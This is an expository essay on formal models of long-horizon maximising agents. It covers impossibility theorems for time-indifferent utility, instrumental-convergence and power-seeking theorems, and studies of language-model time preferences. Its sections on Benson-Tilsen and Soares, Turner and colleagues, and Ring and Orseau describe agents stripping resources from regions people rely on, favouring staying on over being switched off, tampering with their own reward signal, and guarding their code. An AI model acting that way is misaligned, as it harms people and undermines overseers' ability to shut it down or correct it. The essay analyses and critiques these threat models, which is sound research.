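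The method is less helpful if the agent might predictably affect infinitely many places, for example by helping its successors create new universes. The agent may then prefer one plan to another by an infinite margin, or find that each plan is better in infinitely many places and be unable to rank them. Tarsney and Wilkinson think the method is still better than its rivals, but they admit that no one has found a fully satisfactory version of it.

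### What no utility function can do

A group of theorems shows that some such drawback is unavoidable. An endless history records how much gold the agent makes at each date. A utility function treats dates alike if swapping the amounts at any two dates never changes a history's utility. This is Jonsson's definition of time-indifference. The function always ranks more gold higher if one history has higher utility than another whenever it has more gold at some date and no less at any other date.

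The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete, continuous ranking can both treat all dates alike and always prefer more. A ranking is continuous if small enough changes in the amounts cannot reverse a strict preference. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that, even without continuity, no function that assigns a real number to each endless history can have both properties.

The proof can use histories with at most one bar at each date:

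1. Make an endless list of all the fractions between 0 and 1, and assign each one a date.
2. For any number $r$ between 0 and 1, let history $r$ have a bar at every date whose fraction is less than $r$.
3. Adding a bar at the first empty date must raise the utility, so there is a gap on the number line between the utilities of history $r$ and its improved version.
4. Take any larger number $s$. History $s$ has all the bars of history $r$ and infinitely many more. If the added bar is not already among them, exchanging two dates moves it to a date where history $s$ does have a bar, without changing its utility. History $s$ still has more bars, so its utility is higher than that of the improved history $r$.
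5. The gap for $s$ therefore lies entirely above the gap for $r$, and no two gaps overlap.

Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there can be no more gaps than fractions. The fractions can be listed, but there is a gap for every number between 0 and 1, and no list can contain all of those numbers. The utility function therefore cannot exist.

An agent could try to rank histories without giving them numbers. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame 2007) studies complete rankings that treat dates alike in this sense and always rank more above less. The standard axioms of almost all formal economics can neither prove nor disprove that such a ranking exists. Zame concludes that even if one exists, no one can describe it explicitly. In a correction with the same title, Greinecker and Nielsen show that Zame's first theorem is wrong but that the other results, the core of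 the paper, still stand.

Luc Lauwers proved a more general result in 2010, that any such ranking would imply the existence of a non-Ramsey set. Mathematicians can obtain such a set only by assuming, as an axiom, that certain sets exist, without having a way to construct them.

Uncertainty adds another conflict. Tarsney and Wilkinson report that, with infinite futures, no rule can always prefer a plan that raises the expected amount in every place and also always prefer a plan that gives a better result whatever happens.

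A time-indifferent utility maximiser is therefore well defined only if all its possible histories end, or if it gives up part of what the name suggests. An agent that is sure of a last date can add up its gold. If histories can be endless, the agent can keep a real-valued utility function by discounting, or by being indifferent between some histories that contain different amounts of gold, as it is when it uses average reward or bounded utility. It can also replace the utility function with the overtaking criterion, but then it can't compare every pair of histories. Zame's result matters to anyone building such an agent, because a programmer can only write a rule that can be described.

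A function with both properties does exist if it has to rank only the plans that a computer program can generate. The theorem does not rule this out, because those plans can be put in a list and the proof requires more histories than any list can contain. But the function would have to rank many pairs arbitrarily, and it would not cover worlds in which endless random events produce histories that no program could generate.

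### Ninety-nine per cent sure of an end

Suppose a gold maximiser can make $s/10$ bars a year after $s$ years of investment. It assigns a 99% probability to the universe ending after 1,000 years and a 1% probability to it never ending. It can stop and resume investing at any time.

If the agent were certain that the universe would end, it would invest for 500 years and then make 50 bars a year, or 25,000 in all. But with a 1% chance that the universe never ends, every plan that would keep making gold forever has an infinite expected total. An agent that compares only these totals is therefore indifferent between making 25,000 bars in the first thousand years and making none.

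The overtaking criterion removes the indifference but brings back the forum puzzle. Suppose the agent plans to invest for $S$ years in all if the universe never ends. Each year that it invests before year 1,000 saves it a year of investment later, when it could be making $S/10$ bars. Given $S$, it should invest for

$$s=500+0.005\,S$$

of the first thousand years, up to the full 1,000. If it plans to reach 100 bars a year eventually, $S$ is 1,000 and it invests for 505 years before the possible end. If it plans to reach 10,000 bars a year, $S$ is 100,000 and it invests for all 1,000. A plan with a larger $S$ always overtakes one with a smaller $S$, so the agent has no best plan. If it keeps improving its plan, it soon arrives at one with a 99% chance of never making a bar.

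With the bounded utility function $G/(G+10{,}000)$, the agent again invests for 500 years. Any plan that makes gold forever reaches the upper limit of utility if the universe never ends, so the agent's choices in the first thousand years affect its utility only if the universe ends. But if year 1,001 arrives, the agent is in the same position as the agent with the button, with no reason to prefer making 100 bars a year to making 50, or starting this century to starting in a million years.

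An agent that ignores probabilities below 5% also invests for 500 years and then makes 25,000 bars. With a threshold of 0.1%, it has to consider the possibility that the universe never ends, so it still has no optimal policy. The 5% threshold helps only until year 1,000. If the universe survives that year, the agent knows that it will never end and again has no optimal policy.

Comparing only what the agent can affect helps if production must eventually stop even in the endless universe. If the agent can go on making gold forever, this method favours ever more investment, just as the overtaking criterion does. But suppose that even in the endless universe its usable energy runs out in year 10,000. The agent should then invest for 524 of the first 1,000 years and, if the universe continues, resume investing until it has invested for about 4,760 years in all. The 1% chance that the universe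 continues delays the start of production by only 24 years. If the energy would last until year 200,000, however, the same 1% chance makes the agent invest for the whole of the first 1,000 years, even though every quantity in the calculation is finite.

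## Formal models of agents that gather resources or knowledge

The Go player could invest only in lessons, and the factory owner only in machines. A gold maximiser can usually invest in either, so we also need to know which it would choose. Researchers have formally modelled agents that gather resources and agents that gather knowledge, but most of these models include only one of the two activities.

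### Taking what the agent does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides the universe into a finite number of regions, each with a finite number of possible states. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and each action may use up resources or yield new ones. Resources can include energy, metal, and technologies the agent needs to turn other resources into something useful. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions. It may be indifferent to some regions, meaning that what happens there doesn't directly affect its utility.

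Suppose a gold maximiser cares about its vault and is indifferent to a forest next to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy takes resources from the forest under these conditions:

1. The agent can collect resources there by what they call a cheap lunch, a series of actions that always returns whatever the agent puts in and at least once yields something more.
2. Those resources are enough to carry out some plan for the vault, and the plan does not need anything the agent is using in the forest.
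3. The plan leaves the vault in a better state than any plan that takes nothing from the forest.

The proof is short because the third condition directly provides a plan that is better than leaving the forest alone. The result also holds for an agent that cares a little about the forest, as long as it values the improvement in the vault more than the difference between the best and worst states of the forest.

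The worked example is the Bit Universe, in which every region consists of cells containing 0, 1 or X. The agent gains a unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X. Changing a 0 into a 1 uses a unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose the vault has four cells, all 0, and the forest has four cells that the agent can burn. With the vault alone, the agent has to burn two cells to change the other two, and ends up with two 1s. If it burns the whole forest, it has enough energy to change all four vault cells into 1s.

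An agent that did care about the forest would still burn its cells or set them to 1, leaving at most one 0. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue against the suggestion that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would ignore humanity. Even if more energy is available elsewhere, an agent has no reason to leave the energy here unless taking it would use more resources than it yields.

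They give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, because panels eventually return the energy used to build them. But their formal definition requires every step to return what the agent puts in, and a panel returns nothing on the day the agent builds it. The theorem therefore does not cover ordinary investments, which use resources now and return them later, unless one step is long enough to include both.

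In this model, time matters only for the order of actions. Every strategy has finitely many steps and ends with an instruction to halt, and the agent's utility depends only on the final state. Ending with four 1s gives it the same utility after five steps as after a million. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes the agent as adding up utility over all the steps, which would give it a reason to hurry, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares count only the final state. There are finitely many possible final states, so at least one that the agent can reach is at least as good as any other it can reach. The model's assumptions therefore rule out endless investment.

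### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what an agent is likely to do if we don't know its goal. Their agent moves between finitely many states, and its reward at each step depends on its current state. To find which actions are optimal for "most" goals, they take an assignment of rewards to states, swap the rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how often each action is optimal.

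Keeping more options open provably tends to be optimal. Suppose one action leads to a set of possible futures that contains a copy of everything another action would allow, with different states in the same arrangement. If the agent can't reach either set of futures in any other way, then across all the goals made by reshuffling rewards among states, the first action is optimal for at least as many as the second. Being switched off is a state with only one future, so most goals favour staying on. This result holds for every discount factor. In a related result, agents that maximise average reward tend to head for larger sets of final states.

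A small decision tree shows why patience matters. Suppose an agent stands between two doors. The left door leads to a single room that it can never leave, which might represent being switched off. The right door leads to a corridor of $d$ steps, at the end of which the agent can choose one of three such rooms. Every room and corridor step has its own reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent knows these rewards, but we don't.

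On a scale where a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1, the left room is worth its own reward. The right door is worth a weighted average, with a weight of $\gamma^d$ on the best of the three rooms and the remaining weight on the corridor. The best of three random rewards averages 3/4, and a step of the corridor averages 1/2. The chance that the agent goes right is therefore

$$\frac{1-\gamma^d}{2}+\frac{3\gamma^d}{4}=\frac12+\frac{\gamma^d}{4}$$

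| Discount factor | Chance of going right, corridor of 1 step | Chance of going right, corridor of 100 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.999 | 75.0% | 72.6% |
| approaching 1 | 75% | 75% |

An agent with a discount factor of 0 considers only the next step, and one step into the corridor is as likely to be pleasant as the left room. An impatient agent gives little weight to the advantage of having a choice, because that advantage comes only at the end of the corridor. As the discount factor approaches 1, the length of the corridor stops mattering.

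This agent does stop preparing, because once it reaches its favourite room it stays there. Because there are only finitely many states, it eventually runs out of new options, and Turner and colleagues' agents always have an optimal policy. Modelling a factory that can grow forever would require infinitely many states.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly the average reward per step that an agent with a random goal could achieve from it. As the discount factor approaches 1, the power of the left room approaches 1/2 and that of the corridor 3/4. An action that leads to a more powerful state is not always more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment with a discount factor of 1 in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action has only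 a 1/3 probability of being optimal, compared with 2/3 for the second. Going through a powerful state can be a detour if the agent has a shorter route to most of the places it might want to reach.

These theorems are also not stated in terms of resources as such. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with a discount factor close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources, but do not prove it.

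### Why neither theorem involves learning

Both models assume that the agent knows its environment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is "more or less omniscient". Turner and colleagues study policies that are optimal for a known set of states and transition probabilities. Outcomes may still be random, but the agent has nothing to learn about how its environment works.

This assumption determines which investment is better. Suppose one of ten valleys contains enough ore for 100 bars and each of the others contains enough for 10. The agent has one crew, which can dig in one valley, and can buy either a perfect survey or a second crew.

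| What the agent has | Expected bars if it doesn't know the rich valley | Expected bars if it does |
|---|---:|---:|
| One crew | 19 | 100 |
| One crew and a survey | 100 | 100 |
| Two crews | 38 | 110 |

The ignorant agent gains 81 bars from the survey and 19 from the second crew. The informed agent gains nothing from the survey and 10 bars from the second crew. The agents in both theorems, like the informed agent, have nothing to gain from learning, so learning is never worth more to them than acquiring resources. We therefore can't use the theorems to predict that a real agent would prefer mines to surveys.

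Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest extending their model to agents with limited reasoning ability. Such agents might also seek computing power or answers to mathematical questions that take a lot of work to settle.

### An agent whose goal is knowledge

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares four agents similar to AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every computable environment. Each agent starts with a weight for every possible environment and discards the environments that do not fit its observations. The agents differ only in their utility functions and horizons. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to minimize the total weight of the environments that remain $m$ steps ahead.

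Suppose a knowledge-seeking agent gives equal weight to eight maps of an ore field. One experiment would show whether the ore is in the east or the west, leaving four maps with a total weight of 1/2. Another would identify the correct map, leaving a weight of 1/8. The agent chooses the second experiment, even if it has no use for ore. A gold maximiser would spend resources on the more detailed experiment only if the result might change where it digs.

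A gold maximiser learns so that it can get more gold later, but for this agent, knowledge is the goal. It can still have reasons to delay learning. For example, it could use a small telescope tonight or build a large one that provides no observations until it is finished. If the agent had endless time and valued discoveries equally whenever they came, it might keep building larger telescopes, just as the factory owner keeps building machines.

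Ring and Orseau's agent can also postpone its last experiment indefinitely. It values only what it will know $m$ steps from now, and that point moves forward with each step. If one experiment remains and takes a single step, doing it at the next step is as good as doing it now. Ring and Orseau break ties by a fixed order of actions, so if waiting comes first in that order, the agent never does the experiment. However, if there are more experiments than it can do in $m$ steps, it has a reason to start now.

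Ring and Orseau then give each of the four agents a delusion box, a device that changes observations before they reach the agent. Each agent programs its own box.

| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching its goal | Produces those observations |
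| Prediction-seeking | To predict its next observation | Produces an easily predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | To rule out as many environments as possible | Does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be certain that the box works before using it. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 2/3. The knowledge-seeking agent has little reason to use the box because it learns nothing about the rest of the world from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not formal theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers an idealised version that chooses its actions with full knowledge of the environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

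An agent might also never make gold if its goal is to *observe* a full vault, because it can program the box to show one without a mine or a survey. The gold maximiser considered so far assigns utility to what happens in the world, so a false image of a bar has no utility for it. This protects it only if its world model distinguishes false images from real bars.

An agent that gives itself false rewards may still want resources. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent can effectively die. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent then has the same best policy as an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. Such an agent might need energy and defences for as long as it lasts, although it produces nothing outside itself. It may also stop exploring because it could be damaged. The knowledge-seeking agent becomes more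 cautious too, but it keeps studying the world.

### Better models need equipment

An agent that kept refining its world model would also have reasons to keep acquiring resources. Suppose it wants to know what share of the rock in a region contains gold, and the true share is half. Its estimate is typically off by about 5 percentage points with 100 random drill samples, 0.5 points with 10,000, and 0.05 points with a million. Each additional decimal place takes a hundred times as many samples, and the agent needs drills and fuel to collect them.

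Similarly, a telescope needs a mirror with four times the area to collect as much light from a star twice as far away. The resources needed to predict the results of plans can grow even faster as the plans get longer. If the agent has ten possible actions at each step, there are a million possible plans of six steps and a trillion of twelve. Checking them all takes computers, which use up negentropy as long as they have to erase information.

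Benson-Tilsen and Soares recall an extreme example from Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence. He speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. The machine's only goal would be a proof, but an observer could hardly distinguish it from a machine whose goal was to acquire matter.

But some questions take few resources to answer, and a better method of calculation can save more computing than it took to discover. Matter can also be more useful to a knowledge-seeking agent if it is left intact. In the Bit Universe, burning a cell destroys the record of whether it contained a 0 or a 1, so the agent would at least read the cell first. A forest contains much more that the agent might want to study before using it as fuel.

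A gold maximiser has a further reason to limit its research, because building drills and telescopes uses resources that could become gold. Like the Go player, it has to weigh each improvement against what it uses up. If improvements always yield a net gain in gold, though, it has reason to keep acquiring equipment as well as facts.

### What random desires do and do not imply

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests instrumental convergence by drawing an agent's desires at random from all possible desires. He lets the agent care about how it reaches a result as well as the result itself. For any two options, the agent is then as likely to prefer one as the other. He finds biases towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards having more choices later, but no general bias towards gathering resources or improving its own thinking.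 If anything, an agent that makes itself cleverer may leave more to chance, because it can't tell in advance what it will then decide.

One of Gallow's examples resembles the problem of the improving wine. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different one. If there are 100 prizes and the agent's desires are random, the first prize has a 1% chance of being its favourite, so the agent has a 99% chance of waiting. Gallow assumes that the number of possible outcomes is finite. If the prizes never ended and their values were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a better prize would almost certainly come after any the agent could take, so the agent would have no best day to stop.

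Wanting more choices is also different from wanting to survive. In an example from Gallow, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires that picks a complete plan at the start will probably play at least once, because most of the available plans begin with playing a round.

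He also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to spend his life trying to become one. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible should go to the shop without first improving itself or hoarding anything. This example depends on the milk being urgent, because a time-indifferent agent that wanted as much milk as possible delivered, at any date, would have a good reason to acquire resources first, such as cows.

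Gallow's results are a fair test of predictions about an agent whose goals are entirely unknown. But we know that a gold maximiser wants gold, and that mines and surveys usually lead to more of it, so his results do not count against the prediction that it will invest in them. His point about trade-offs still applies, because an investment has to raise the agent's expected total of gold by more than any other use of the same resources would.

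### Counting states and comparing kinds of power

Thorstad argues mainly against the claim that a wide range of artificial agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares establish little about agents that care about people, and that designers could choose to give the human region a large weight. He finds it unsurprising that an agent takes resources from a region it doesn't care about, and compares this to grinding coffee beans every morning.

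Thorstad's deeper objection to Turner and colleagues concerns how they count states. He imagines replacing the single switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. In the example with two doors, a very patient agent goes right 75% of the time. If the left door led to nine connected rooms instead of one, the figure would fall to 25%. A prediction that depends so heavily on how the modeller divides up the possibilities is weak evidence about a real agent. Thorstad adds that a sophisticated agent would probably value Dreamland's states about equally, in which case their number would be a poor guide to what the agent does.

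These objections matter less for an agent whose goal we have specified. If more ore means more gold, we can predict that a gold maximiser will want ore without counting states. But the objections do show that we cannot use either theorem to predict how much ore it would acquire.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees with the critics that earlier theorems rest on narrow assumptions, but he defends part of the claim. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger set, and will risk a bad outcome to get it if the risk is small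 enough.

Tarsney counts both information and resources such as money and energy as forms of power in this framework, because they can make new lotteries available to an agent. Free information never reduces the agent's options, since the agent can always ignore what it learns. But when an agent chooses between a survey and a mine, each usually offers some lotteries that the other doesn't, so neither gives the agent more power than the other in this sense.

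He proves that no complete ranking can fill this gap. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. With option A, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other nine become equally likely. With option B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8.3% each. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers A, because A guarantees a perfect outcome while B leaves an 8.3% chance of the worthless one. An agent that values only one outcome prefers B, which makes that outcome 25% likely instead of 11%. Without knowing more about the agent's goals, we cannot predict which option it is more likely to choose.

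Tarsney thinks his results are more useful for predicting what agents do when they have a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most agents unless their other prospects were already excellent or trying for it meant giving up a great deal. He expects the results to predict relatively little in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. All his decision trees are finite, so they do not show whether an agent that does not discount the future would ever stop gathering power and use it.

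### Time preferences in language models

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) adapted experiments designed for people to measure how language models choose between earlier and later rewards, and compared several models with a human sample. The study measured how far each model's choices shifted between future-oriented and present-oriented prompts. Two models built for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options under future-oriented prompts, but only partly adapted their choices to the identity or location of the person they were deciding for. The models that reasoned correctly about time also tended to favour the future when deciding for themselves as AI systems.

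Later work suggests that these preferences are not very stable. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that models behave very differently from people and seem to have inconsistent time preferences across contexts. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) found a pattern of activity inside the model Qwen3-32B that separates short-term from long-term answers. Strengthening or weakening this pattern made the model much more or less willing to wait for a larger sum of money.

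Such experiments can show whether a model's advice favours the present and how easily someone can change that. They provide much less evidence about a maximiser. An agent that takes the earlier payment may do so because it expects to earn a return on it, not because it discounts the future, just as the gold maximiser values a machine today above one next year. And if a model's choices change with the wording of a question, they may not come from any fixed utility function.

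The experiments also offer rewards at fixed dates, so they do not test whether a model would put off a task forever. A better test would offer a reward that keeps growing until the model collects it, as in Hutter's example. Even then, a model that had waited a thousand steps might still have been planning to collect at the next step.
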